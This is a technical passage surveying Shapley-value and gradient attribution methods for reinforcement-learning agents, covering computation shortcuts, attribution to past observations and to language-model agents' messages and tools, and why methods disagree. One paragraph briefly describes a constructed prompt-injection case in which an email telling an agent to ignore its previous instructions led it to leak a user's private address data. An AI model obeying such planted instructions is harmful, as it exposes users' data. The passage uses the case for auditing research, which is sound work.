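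The softmax depends only on differences between logits. Here $z_1 - z_2 = x_1$ for both agents, so they have identical policies. The table gives integrated gradients for the observation (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0).

| Target | Agent A: attributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Agent B: attributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| First logit | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Logit difference $z_1 - z_2$ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
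| Probability of the first action | 0.23 and 0 | 0.23 and 0 |

With the first logit as the target, $x_2$ seems as important as $x_1$ for agent B, although it never affects what the agent does. This doesn't violate implementation invariance, because the agents' first logits are different functions. For both logit targets, Shapley values match integrated gradients with the same baseline, because the targets are linear.

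*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function of the input to all of a classifier's logits can change their gradients arbitrarily without affecting the training loss. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) notes that training therefore doesn't push a classifier to relate such shifts to the image systematically. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows how someone could exploit this by altering a classifier. The alteration left the output probabilities and the heatmaps computed from them unchanged, but heatmaps computed from the logits no longer located the soccer ball in a picture.

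These results come from classifiers, but the same reasoning applies to an agent whose training objective uses only its action probabilities. It also applies to the perturbation maps of Greydanus and colleagues, which measure changes in an Atari agent's logits. A patch of the frame could appear important in these maps because it shifts all the logits together.

The part that the Q values of all actions in a state have in common carries information. Adding 5 to every Q value leaves the best action the same but makes the predicted returns wrong, and training would correct it. A single Q value is therefore a reasonable target for explaining the agent's predicted return, but the difference between two Q values is better for explaining why it chose one action over another, because subtracting removes what the actions have in common.

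The logit difference and the probability both describe the policy correctly, but they can divide the credit between features in different proportions. Suppose a lander's logit difference between the main engine and doing nothing is $6v + 2h$, where velocity $v$ and height $h$ both rise from 0 to 1, and the other two actions are unavailable. The Shapley values for the logit difference are 6 and 2. For the probability, which rises from 0.5 to 0.9997, they are about 0.31 and 0.19. Either feature alone makes the main engine much more likely, so whichever is added first in the Shapley calculation gets most of the credit. The probability is a better target for finding out what makes the agent act. Once the probability is close to 1, the logit difference is better for finding out how strongly each feature favours the action.

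With more than two actions, a feature can raise the probability of firing the main engine just by lowering the score of a side engine. Comparing the feature's attributions for all four actions shows which actions lost the probability that the main engine gained. These attributions sum to zero because the action probabilities always sum to 1.

### Continuous actions

A robot arm may choose any torque within a range, so the probability of one exact torque is generally zero. For such agents, Beechey and colleagues use the mean action $m(s)$ of a Gaussian policy with a fixed variance as the target:

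$$v(S) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_S)\,m(s')$$

Averaging torques makes sense because they are quantities, unlike the numbers that label a lander's engines. The attributions have the units of the action, so a pendulum's angular velocity might add 0.8 newton metres to the torque. An arm with several joints needs a separate set of attributions for each joint. If the agent also learns the action's variance, attributions for the mean give no credit to a feature that changes only the variance, making the agent act more cautiously or more randomly.

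Beechey and colleagues suggest extending the outcome game by using a Gaussian around this average torque in the explained state, but they leave the details to future work. The average could be a poor choice if, for example, the agent would apply a torque of −1 in half of the matching states and +1 in the other half. The altered agent would then apply a torque near 0, which the original agent never uses, and the return could be much worse than with −1 or +1. The sampling method they propose for discrete actions would avoid this, because it draws a matching state at random and takes the action the agent would take there, so the torque would be close to −1 or +1. The two procedures are equivalent with discrete actions, but they can give different outcome attributions with continuous actions.

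### Why this action and not another?

People often want to know why an agent chose one action over another. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, developed counterfactual Shapley values for this purpose. One of their targets is the difference in Q values between the best action $a^*$ and an alternative $a$:

$$\Delta Q(s, a^*, a) = Q(s, a^*) - Q(s, a)$$

Another target averages this difference over the alternatives. A second pair uses the values of the states the actions lead to. For all of these targets, the researchers train a separate network for each subset of features, which raises the retraining problems described earlier.

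Linearity lets a user compare two actions by subtracting one action's SVERL attributions from the other's. Shi and colleagues therefore overstate the difference between the methods when they argue that SVERL can't explain why an agent prefers one action to another. The counterfactual results are subtractions of this kind. In the top-left corner of one grid, where going right is best, the two coordinates have attributions of 3.2 and 7.8 for the value of the state to the right, and 3.2 and 5.8 for the value of staying put, which is what happens if the agent tries to go up. The counterfactual Shapley values are the differences, 0 and 2.

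Shi and colleagues conclude that the second coordinate contributes more to the decision, which matches their intuition that going right mainly changes that coordinate. But the attributions show which coordinate makes the next state better, not which one the agent had to observe to choose its action. Going right is best in every state of this grid before the target, so the agent doesn't need to observe either coordinate, just as in Gridworld-A.

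The explanation can also change with the alternative action used for comparison. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a frozen lake without falling into holes, the best move in one state was compared with each of the other three. The two coordinates' attributions were 0.77 and 1.21 in the comparison with the second-best move, and 2.75 and 2.64 in the comparison with the worst. The averages over all three alternatives were 1.58 and 1.90, which hide the first coordinate's larger attribution in the comparison with the worst move.

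### Explaining a habit instead of a single decision

Some problems don't show up in any single decision. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, give the example of a music recommender that plays the same song in response to 10% of all queries. The song may be a reasonable choice each time, and only the frequency is strange. They propose explaining a behaviour measure $m(\pi)$, which is any function that turns a whole policy into one number. For a self-driving car that follows other cars too closely, the measure could be

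$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim D_{\text{close}}}\bigl[1 - \pi(\text{slower} \mid o)\bigr]$$

where $D_{\text{close}}$ is a fixed set of observations in which the car ahead is near. Other measures compare two actions given the same observation, or the same action given two observations. A measure of the second type could express how much more likely a lander is to fire its main engine with its legs up than with its legs down.

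Rachum and colleagues suggest adapting SVERL's outcome game by replacing the return with $m(\pi)$, but they don't implement this. The tailgating measure is an average of action probabilities, so by linearity its Shapley values would be the averages of the ordinary behaviour attributions over the observations in $D_{\text{close}}$. This doesn't hold for a measure of how jerkily a robot moves, for example, because that measure squares the difference between successive actions.

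The method would fail on the recommender if the measure covered the agent's normal traffic. Beechey and colleagues prove that, with conditional removal, each feature's behaviour attributions average zero over the steady-state distribution. Hiding a feature spreads the repeated song over different queries, but it still plays in 10% of them, so all the attributions would be zero. With marginal removal, individual features could have nonzero attributions, but they would still sum to zero. To get a useful explanation, the user would have to choose a narrower set of queries, such as those from people who dislike the song.

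Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the observations is difficult in general. If one car starts to overtake 20 metres behind the vehicle ahead and another starts at 10 metres, a measure based on observations at 20 metres will miss the second car's overtaking. Overtaking also takes several actions at different times. A policy may do something senseless in a situation it never encounters, so a measure that includes such situations could show a habit that the agent never displays.

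## How are the attributions computed for large agents and long episodes?

Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute, because each extra feature doubles the number of coalitions. The lander's eight features form 256. With conditional removal, the value of each coalition is also an average over the states the agent visits, so one explanation takes about $2^n \cdot |\mathcal{S}|$ operations for $n$ features and $|\mathcal{S}|$ states. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) reached the practical limit for exact behaviour and prediction attributions with a version of Mastermind that has 15 features and over 100,000 states, which requires more than three billion operations per explanation. They couldn't compute exact outcome attributions for that game, because every coalition in every state also needs its own estimate of the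 return. Four stacked game frames of 84 by 84 pixels have 28,224 features, and the number of their coalitions has about 8,500 digits.

### Shortcuts for a single explanation

The simplest shortcut averages the features' contributions over a random sample of orders of arrival instead of all $n!$. Evaluating one order of $n$ features takes $n+1$ evaluations of the characteristic function and gives one marginal contribution per feature. Efficiency holds exactly even with a single order.

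If the target is a probability, marginal contributions lie between −1 and 1, so sampling 10,000 orders gives a standard error of 0.01 or less for any number of features. For the lander, evaluating all 256 coalitions would take less computation. For the four game frames, 10,000 orders take about 280 million evaluations, and an error of 0.01 would still be far larger than a typical pixel's share.

KernelSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses the fact that the Shapley values are also the solution to a regression problem. They minimise

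$$\sum_{S} w(S)\Bigl(v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad w(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

over all coalitions except the empty and the full one, provided that the attributions satisfy efficiency. In the lander example with two features, velocity alone adds 0.3, height alone adds 0.1, and the total is 0.6. The closest fit that adds up to 0.6 is 0.4 and 0.2, as before. KernelSHAP fits this regression to a random sample of coalitions. With eight features, 44% of the total weight falls on coalitions of one or seven features. Each sampled coalition provides information about every feature, but with too few samples the attributions vary from run to run. The usual version also relies on marginal removal.

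DeepSHAP avoids sampling coalitions by using the structure of the network. It builds on the layer-by-layer method DeepLIFT, so one backward pass per baseline gives every feature's attribution. *XRL-Bench*, a benchmark of explanation methods for agents by Xiong, Hu and colleagues, describes it as the fastest such method for neural networks. However, it assumes that attributions computed layer by layer combine into the Shapley values of the whole network, which is often false. For example, DeepLIFT can give different attributions to two networks with identical outputs, although their Shapley values must be equal.

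GradientSHAP draws a random baseline and a random point on the straight line from that baseline to the observation. It multiplies the gradient at this point by the difference between the observation and the baseline, then averages the result over many draws. This average converges to expected gradients, which can differ from the Shapley values when the output curves as a single feature changes.

TreeSHAP computes Shapley values for decision trees in polynomial time, because a tree's output depends only on the few features it tests on the way to each leaf. Xiong and colleagues' method, TabularSHAP, applies it to neural network agents. TabularSHAP records the agent's states and actions, fits a surrogate ensemble of trees that predicts the action from the state, and runs TreeSHAP on the ensemble. They argue that tree ensembles often imitate an agent well when each feature has its own meaning,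 unlike a pixel. One of their agents plays an online basketball game whose states have 520 features.

A surrogate can predict the agent's actions perfectly and still use the wrong features. On the vehicle's route, the arrow and the distance predict the turn equally well, so a tree may test only the distance even if the vehicle's policy follows the arrow. TreeSHAP would then explain the tree correctly but give all the credit to a feature that the agent ignores.

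Integrated gradients take much less computation than sampled Shapley values when there are many features. The 20 to 300 steps that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend don't depend on the number of features, since one backward pass gives the gradient for all of them. Explaining the four game frames therefore takes at most a few hundred forward and backward passes. Using many baselines multiplies this number, so 200 baselines with 50 steps each take 10,000 gradients. GradientSHAP reduces the number by computing only one gradient per random baseline.

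### How FastSVERL learns the attributions

All of these calculations must be repeated for every new state. Beechey and Şimşek's method, FastSVERL, instead trains neural networks that output the attributions for any state in a single pass. It covers SVERL's three games and uses conditional removal.

The first network estimates the characteristic function. It receives a visited state with a random subset of features hidden, and learns to predict the agent's action probability in the full state by minimising

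$$\mathbb{E}_{s,a,S}\Bigl[\bigl(\pi(a \mid s) - \hat{\pi}(a \mid s_S)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The conditional average minimises squared error, so a well-trained network outputs $v(S)$ in the behaviour game. For prediction attributions, the training targets are value estimates instead.

The network receives a placeholder for each hidden feature. The earlier objection to placeholders doesn't apply here, because this separate network learns what they mean and the agent never receives them.

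The second network, the Shapley model, receives a state and an action and outputs one number $\hat{\phi}_i$ per feature. It minimises the same weighted error as KernelSHAP, averaged over visited states and all actions, with the first network supplying $v(S)$. Its outputs don't have to satisfy efficiency during training, so FastSVERL corrects them afterwards by dividing the shortfall equally:

$$\phi_i = \hat{\phi}_i + \frac{1}{n}\Bigl(v(N) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{j}\hat{\phi}_j\Bigr)$$

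In the example with velocity and height, the best uncorrected outputs are 0.3 and 0.1. They fall 0.2 short of the total of 0.6, so each feature gets another 0.1, which gives the correct values of 0.4 and 0.2. Beechey and Şimşek prove that the corrected outputs are exact if both networks are flexible enough and training finds the best solution. Real training may fall short of this, and the correction makes such errors harder to notice because the attributions always add up to the right total. Users therefore can't check accuracy by comparing their sum with that total, as they can with integrated gradients. The correction also assigns part of any error to features that the agent doesn't use.

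#### Outcomes

Outcome attributions require the return for each combination of explained state and coalition. In Mastermind-222, the smallest version of the game, the codes have two letters from an alphabet of two, and the agent has two guesses. Its 8 features form 256 coalitions, so its 53 states give $256 \times 53 = 13{,}568$ combinations, each with its own altered policy.

FastSVERL replaces these policies with one conditioned policy that takes the explained state and the coalition as extra inputs. In the explained state, this policy uses the first network's probabilities. A single value network with the same extra inputs learns the expected returns.

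The value network can learn from new episodes, drawing a new explained state and coalition at each step. In a large environment, though, the agent will rarely be in the drawn state, so the network would learn little from these episodes about acting there without some features. The network can also learn Q values from the agent's stored experience. FastSVERL then averages the explained state's Q values, weighted by the altered policy's action probabilities. Beechey and Şimşek have no convergence proof for this network, because none is generally known for deep reinforcement learning.

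#### Old data

The first two networks should train on states that the current policy visits. If the agent can no longer act in the environment, the only stored states may come from earlier versions of its policy. FastSVERL weights each stored state $s_t$ by

$$\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $a_t$ is the stored action and $\pi_t$ the policy that chose it. In Mastermind-222, this importance weighting gave lower errors than unweighted old data but higher errors than fresh data. In a small grid, it helped only when Beechey and Şimşek scaled the weights in each batch to sum to 1, and unscaled weights were worse than none.

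It isn't clear why the weighting helps. If the earlier policy gave every action some probability, the weights average to 1 in each state:

$$\sum_a \pi_t(a \mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_t(a \mid s)} = 1$$

On average, they therefore leave the mix of states unchanged, although the mix is what needs correcting.

#### Training without the first network

A simpler variant of FastSVERL skips the first network. When the Shapley model needs a value of $v(S)$, the program picks one visited state that matches the known features and uses the agent's action probability there. This adds noise, but the variance of the noise doesn't depend on the Shapley model's output, so the best solution stays the same. In Mastermind-222, the variant halved the total training time and was as accurate as training on exact values of $v(S)$.

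However, it needs stored states that match the known features, and such states are scarce when the features are continuous, as most of the lander's are.

### How well does FastSVERL work?

In Mastermind-222, where Beechey and Şimşek could compute the exact values, every network's mean squared error fell below 0.01. The typical error could still be close to 0.1, which would be large for an attribution of an action's probability. Outcome attributions depend on a chain of three networks, and the later networks were less accurate when they trained on the earlier ones' estimates instead of exact values.

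The explanation networks can also train alongside the agent. Their errors rose sharply when the agent suddenly improved if they were updated only once or twice per agent update, but stayed fairly low with ten or fifty updates.

Beechey and Şimşek tested how the computation grows using Hypercube, a grid with $n$ dimensions and side length $l$, which has $n$ features and $l^n$ states. The number of updates needed to reach a loss of 0.01 grew roughly polynomially with the number of states when the number of features was fixed. Adding features without changing the number of states made little difference. But adding features usually adds states too. With a side length of 3, the grid has 81 states in four dimensions and 6,561 in eight.

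They also trained the networks on three much larger versions of Mastermind, which use four-letter codes drawn from a three-letter alphabet. The middle digit in each name is the number of guesses. The losses are for the Shapley models.

| Version | Features | States, at least | Updates for the first network (behaviour) | Updates for the Shapley model (behaviour) | Final loss, behaviour | Final loss, outcome |
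|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastermind-443 | 24 | $4.3 \times 10^7$ | 1.10 million | 0.73 million | 0.0013 | 0.16 |
| Mastermind-453 | 30 | $3.5 \times 10^9$ | 1.29 million | 0.78 million | 0.0010 | 0.63 |
| Mastermind-463 | 36 | $2.8 \times 10^{11}$ | 1.18 million | 0.71 million | 0.0019 | 0.76 |

The number of updates hardly changed even though the number of states grew more than 6,000-fold, perhaps because a trained agent visits only a tiny fraction of the possible boards.

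Nobody could check the accuracy of these attributions, because computing the exact values is infeasible. A low loss only means that the Shapley model fits the first network's estimates, which may be wrong. A high loss doesn't prove that the attributions are wrong, since no set of additive attributions can exactly reproduce $v(S)$ when three or more features interact. The rising outcome loss could reflect more interaction between features, worse estimates or the larger rewards in games with more guesses.

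In Mastermind-463, an agent had guessed AACA, CCCC, CBCC and BCCC, and its next guess was CCCB. FastSVERL gave positive attributions to features of the second, third and fourth guesses and neutral attributions to those of the first. Beechey and Şimşek consider this logical because the later guesses already show that the code has one B and three Cs, which makes the first guess redundant.

But the later guesses leave two possible codes, CCBC and CCCB. Only the clue for AACA, one correct letter in the right position, rules out CCBC. The neutral attribution may therefore be an approximation error. It could also be correct if the agent's later guesses depended on the first clue and so already revealed it.

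### Attributing a decision to past observations

If an agent stacks frames or has a memory, its past observations can also be players. A lander with a memory and eight features per step would have 2,400 players after 300 steps.

Attributing a decision only to the present observation takes less computation but can miss the reason for the decision. Suppose an agent sees an arrow at the start of a corridor, remembers it, and turns right at the end, where the walls always look the same. If the user keeps the memory fixed and hides parts of the present observation, the agent still turns right every time, so all coalitions have the same value and every attribution is zero. Adding the memory as a single extra player would attribute the decision to the memory but would not show which past observation mattered.

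Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *TimeSHAP*, consider both of these options for recurrent networks, which update a memory at every step. They choose to hide parts of the whole sequence and rerun the network, so that the memory changes too. TimeSHAP arranges the sequence in a matrix with one row per feature and one column per event. It can hide a row, which removes a feature from the entire history, or a column, which removes one event. It replaces hidden entries with the features' average values in the training data and uses KernelSHAP to compute an attribution for each row or column.

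A long history still has too many columns, so TimeSHAP combines old events that have little effect. It splits the sequence into an older and a more recent block, treats each block as a player, and computes their Shapley values from four coalitions. The recent block starts with only the latest event, and TimeSHAP adds earlier events one by one until the older block's attribution is close enough to zero. It then keeps the older block as a single player. This greatly reduces the computation, but it can hide important events in the older block if their positive and negative effects cancel.

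Bento and colleagues tested TimeSHAP on a recurrent network that detects when criminals take over bank accounts. In 1,000 sequences that the network had flagged, pruning reduced the median history from about 139 events to 14 players. This raised the share of sequences short enough for an exact calculation from 10% to 58%. The attributions were still noisy, with a standard deviation across ten runs of 0.98 times their mean, compared with 1.71 without pruning.

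On average, the latest event accounted for 41% of the score and earlier events for 59%. In one sequence with a score of 0.84, the latest transaction contributed only 0.001, while a change to the account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48.

TimeSHAP's attributions are harder to interpret when the model is an agent, because the agent's actions affect its later observations. If a user hides a lander's tilt at step 20 but keeps it at steps 19 and 21, the craft seems to straighten and tilt again within two steps. An agent also makes a decision at every step. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) adapts TimeSHAP to models that make a prediction at each step, and explains each prediction from all the steps so far.

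Grouping by object can also reduce the number of players. The ball, the two paddles and the score in Pong form 16 coalitions, although someone first has to locate these objects in the frame. Treating each of four stacked frames as one player also gives 16 coalitions, but shows only which frame mattered. The Shapley value of a group can differ from the sum of its members' separate values, as with the two identical altimeters.

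Integrated gradients don't have this problem, since the attributions of a ball's pixels can be added up. A backward pass through a recurrent network also reaches all past observations at once, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the episode. However, Bento and colleagues point out that gradients can vanish over long sequences.

### Messages and tools as players

Language-model agents act on a growing history of instructions, messages and tool results. Researchers usually attribute these agents' decisions to whole messages or tools, because the history can contain many thousands of words.

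*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) treats the available tools as players. The value of a coalition is the similarity between the agent's response with only those tools and its response with all of them, measured by comparing numerical representations of the two texts. In tests with GPT-4o-mini and up to eight tools, the calculator received the highest attribution for arithmetic questions and the stock-price tool for questions about shares. Removing the tool with the highest attribution reduced the similarity by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.05 for the tool with the lowest. This is weak evidence of fidelity, because the test uses the same similarity measure as the attributions. A response with the wrong number may also score as very similar to one with the right number.

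Horovicz samples half of the coalitions, which reduces the number of agent runs to about 130 for eight tools. Because the fraction is fixed, the number of runs still grows exponentially with the number of tools, and 20 tools would take more than 500,000. The attributions also cover a single prompt and response and don't account for the order in which the agent called its tools.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, attribute an action to the messages, thoughts, tool results and memories that came before it. They reveal these components in chronological order and record how much each one raises the log-probability of the action:

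$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_{i-1})$$

This takes only one evaluation per component, but it uses just one of the orders of arrival that the Shapley value averages over, so it violates symmetry. If two messages contain the same instruction, the first may get nearly all the credit. In one of eight constructed cases, an agent read an email containing hidden instructions and sent a user's private address data to a stranger. The email received the highest score, and a further analysis of its sentences identified the one that began by telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions.

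In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) point out that different parts of one action can have different sources. For example, an airline agent may cancel a reservation because company policy allows it, but take the reservation number from the customer's message. Liu and colleagues therefore specify which aspect of the action to explain, much as SVERL users must choose a target.

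Liu and colleagues' method computes the gradient of a small model's preference for the observed action over an alternative, and gives more weight to words related to the question. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas removing each part of the history in turn or revealing the parts chronologically takes about 41 forward passes. With one small model, the method ranked the correct source first in 57% of cases, compared with 32% for removal and 0.1% for chronological order. With another, removal did better, at 45% to 38%. They acknowledge that, because the small model isn't the one that acted, the method's scores identify text relevant to a question but don't show what the acting model computed.

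In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the players are whole agents, and a language model judges how their outputs are connected. *SAVOIR* (2026) divides the expected success of a conversation among the things an agent said, but uses the Shapley values as training rewards rather than as explanations. *Tokengeist* (2026) scores earlier turns of a conversation as sources of a later turn. It handles tool results separately because the model didn't write them.

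### Integrating the gradient of a reward

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one has no useful gradient, so integrated gradients can't use it as a target directly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, solve this with the policy gradient, a standard formula in reinforcement learning. It expresses the gradient of the expected reward $J$ through the log-probabilities of the actions:

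$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial h_i} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \frac{\partial \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t; h_t)}{\partial h_{t,i}}\,A(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $h_{t,i}$ is the activation of network component $i$ at step $t$, and $A$ is the advantage of the action. Their method, Integrated Policy Gradient, uses this gradient in the integrated gradients formula, with activations in place of observed features. Li and colleagues apply it to language models that solve reasoning problems, treating each generated token as an action. They amplify the components with the highest attributions and report that this can improve the models' reasoning.

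In their formula, the answers are sampled from the original model, and only the token probabilities change along the path. The attributions therefore sum to a change in log-probabilities weighted by the advantages, which only approximates the change in expected reward.

Integrated Policy Gradient assigns credit to internal components, but a user could apply the same formula to observations. For example, they could change the height that a lander's policy receives without changing the lander's real height. This would bring integrated gradients closer to SVERL's global outcome game.

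## Why do attribution methods disagree about the same agent?

Attribution methods often disagree about a single decision. The table gives two invented sets of attributions for a lander that fires its main engine with probability 0.9, compared with 0.3 on average. Both sets add up to the difference of 0.6. The ranks are by absolute value.

| Feature | Chart A | Rank in A | Chart B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
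| Vertical velocity | +0.40 | 1 | +0.30 | 1 |
| Height | +0.20 | 2 | +0.05 | 5 |
| Angle | −0.10 | 3 | +0.14 | 2 |
| Angular velocity | +0.06 | 4 | −0.03 | 7 |
| Horizontal velocity | +0.04 | 5 | −0.04 | 6 |
| Horizontal position | −0.03 | 6 | +0.01 | 8 |
| Left leg | +0.02 | 7 | +0.09 | 3 |
| Right leg | +0.01 | 8 | +0.08 | 4 |

Vertical velocity ranks first in both charts. But height drops from second to fifth, and the angle makes firing less likely in chart A and more likely in chart B.

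### Measuring the disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists when they consider two explanations to conflict. Most said explanations conflict when they differ in their top features, the order of those features, or their signs. Krishna and colleagues turned the answers into six measures. Four use only the $k$ highest-ranked features, and the table below uses $k = 3$. The last column gives the average for two charts with random ranks and signs.

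| Measure | What it counts | Charts A and B | Random charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top $k$ that both charts contain | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Rank agreement | The same, but only features in the same position | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Sign agreement | The same, but only features with the same sign | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Signed rank agreement | The same, but only features with the same position and sign | 0.33 | 0.06 |
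| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient | 0.33 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order in both charts | 0.64 | 0.50 |

Spearman's coefficient uses the difference $d$ between a feature's two ranks. The squared differences sum to 56, so for $n = 8$ features

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \cdot 56}{8 \cdot 63} = 0.33$$

Ranking by signed value instead of absolute value would give a coefficient of −0.02, so a report of rank correlation needs to include the ranking method.

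It also needs to state $k$. Feature agreement between charts A and B is 1 for $k = 1$, 0.5 for $k = 2$ and 0.67 for $k = 3$, and must return to 1 when $k$ includes all eight features. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, found that measured agreement on a text classifier depended on $k$, and that the effect varied between methods. They suggest choosing $k$ separately for each chart by counting the words with higher attributions than their neighbours. This wouldn't work for a lander's features, which have no natural order.

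Ranks also don't show the size of a difference. A change of 0.07 in attribution moves the left leg four places, while a change of 0.24 moves the angle only one. Users can compare Shapley values and integrated gradients directly when both explain the same target against the same reference, because they then have the same units and the same total. Almost all of the data scientists thought values from different methods were not comparable, because LIME gives regression coefficients and SHAP gives shares of an output. That is a good reason to use ranks for LIME.

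### How often explanations of classifiers conflict

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on tabular, text and image classifiers. One network predicted the risk category of criminal defendants from seven features. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked these features in negatively correlated orders for some defendants. Estimation error can hardly explain this, since the Shapley values were computed from all 128 coalitions of features and integrated gradients used 1,500 steps.

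Feature agreement was somewhat higher than most of the other measures, but this is weak evidence of agreement because, with $k = 5$ and only seven features, any two charts share at least three of their top five features, and two random charts share 71% of them on average. On a news classifier, where every word is a feature, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.

On the tabular data, the methods fell into two groups. The plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and input times gradient agreed with integrated gradients. Methods from different groups disagreed strongly. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, while the other two compare the input with a reference, so the two groups' rankings can both be right.

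But the grouping doesn't hold everywhere. On the news classifier, integrated gradients correlated better with the other gradient methods than with LIME or KernelSHAP. Kamp and colleagues found the highest agreement between LIME and a version of SHAP, and the lowest in pairs that included integrated gradients or input times gradient. Users therefore can't assume that two methods that agree on one model will agree on another, let alone on an agent.

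#### How practitioners choose

In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting charts for the defendants and asked which chart they would rely on. The participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements in which it appeared, and input times gradient in 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date. For another third, they said one chart fitted their intuition better.

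Fourteen participants had run into such conflicts in their own work. Half of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of deciding, and two suggested measuring fidelity. Relying on intuition is the most worrying answer, because if a lander has learned to use something foolish, the accurate chart will look wrong and the user will reject it.

### Is the baseline mainly to blame?

Koenen and Wright tested attribution methods on networks trained on artificial data, where the true effect of each variable was known. Over 1,000 test cases, they measured how closely a variable's attributions tracked its true effects. Plain gradients did not track the true effects, while integrated gradients with an average baseline and methods based on Shapley values tracked them closely.

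Preprocessing mattered because it changes what an input of zero means. When the continuous inputs were unscaled, or only divided by their largest absolute value, methods with a zero baseline did worse, especially if the effects were nonlinear. Using the average as the baseline fixed this for integrated gradients. Most methods agreed when the inputs were standardised and each category had its own 0-or-1 column. Koenen and Wright conclude that disagreement is "mainly caused by different baselines."

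Two sets of attributions can correlate across many cases and still conflict in a single chart. Suppose the output rises by 1 for each unit of a variable whose average is 2. For values of 3 and 1, a zero baseline gives attributions of 3 and 1, and an average baseline gives 1 and −1. The two sets correlate perfectly, but the variable could rank first in a chart with one baseline and last with the other.

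The experiment's design also removed two other possible causes of disagreement. Its variables were independent, so marginal and conditional removal would give the same result. Its formulas summed separate effects, so any path from the same baseline would give the same attributions. By contrast, a lander's height and velocity are correlated, and its policy may respond to them in combination. The study therefore shows that baselines can cause much of the disagreement, but not that they are the main cause in agents.

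Koenen and Wright also tested which methods could separate ten variables with an effect from ten without one. For linear effects, plain gradients did this almost perfectly, and better than integrated gradients. Plain gradients had failed the earlier test, so the best method depended on the question being asked.

### A comparison on a scheduling agent

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI* (Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues, 2024) compares DeepSHAP with input times gradient on an agent built for a German household appliance maker. The agent chooses which of eight product types to make next. Its reward penalises low stocks of products in demand and the effort of switching between products.

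Fischer and colleagues derived two hypotheses from the reward and from knowledge of the factory. High demand or low stock should make the agent more likely to produce an item, and having just produced it should make the agent more likely to continue. They checked the attributions for 103 decisions against these hypotheses. The DeepSHAP results largely fitted both hypotheses for the four products the agent made, although the evidence for the rarest was limited. Input times gradient supported both for only two products. In another week, when the agent made just two product types, the DeepSHAP results fitted again, while input times gradient gave contradictory results.

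The paper gives no agreement score, but its discussion of product 5, which the agent made most often, allows a rough count. It describes ten features for each method, and five appear in both lists with effects in the same direction. Two random selections of ten from the agent's 33 features would share about three.

Three of the five features that appear only for DeepSHAP are indicators that the last product was type 1, 7 or 8. These indicators are zero in most decisions, so input times gradient gives them no credit in those decisions. DeepSHAP compares the observation with a reference made up of other states, so it can credit the fact that the last product was *not* type 8. At least part of the disagreement therefore probably comes from the reference.

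The hypotheses are a weak test of which method is right. They describe what a well-trained agent should do, so a method that correctly exposed a fault in the agent would fail the test. They can also predict opposite effects for the same feature. Having just made product 5 is a reason to make it again, but if another product is running out, it is a reason to switch. Almost any sign for this feature's attribution can therefore fit the hypotheses.

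### Changing one choice at a time

Two attribution charts for the same observation can differ because they use different targets, removal rules, baselines or paths, or because they have too much estimation error. The scheduling study changed several of these at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. A user can find out by starting from one reference calculation and changing a single choice in each further run.

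For example, take the lander whose logit difference between the main engine and doing nothing is $6v + 2h$. Suppose it spends half of its steps falling fast from a height, with $v = h = 1$, and the other half hovering close to the ground, with $v = h = 0$. The table shows attributions for the first state. The reference run attributes the probability of firing, using marginal removal and exact Shapley values.

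| Run | Velocity | Height | Velocity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference run | 0.154 | 0.096 | 62% |
| Different target: logit difference | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Different removal rule: conditional | 0.125 | 0.125 | 50% |
| Different path: straight lines (expected gradients) | 0.187 | 0.062 | 75% |
| Estimation error: one order, velocity first | 0.249 | 0.001 | almost 100% |
| Estimation error: one order, height first | 0.059 | 0.190 | 24% |

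In practice, estimation error should be checked first, because it can be larger than all the other differences. A user can test for it by repeating the reference run with new random samples and then with a larger budget. If the repeats differ from each other as much as the two original charts do, the charts don't yet show that the methods disagree.

Comparing only the final charts can also hide differences. Shapley values for the logit difference and expected gradients for the probability both attribute 75% to velocity. The two calculations use different targets and paths, but the effects of these differences happen to cancel, so a user could mistake the match for confirmation.

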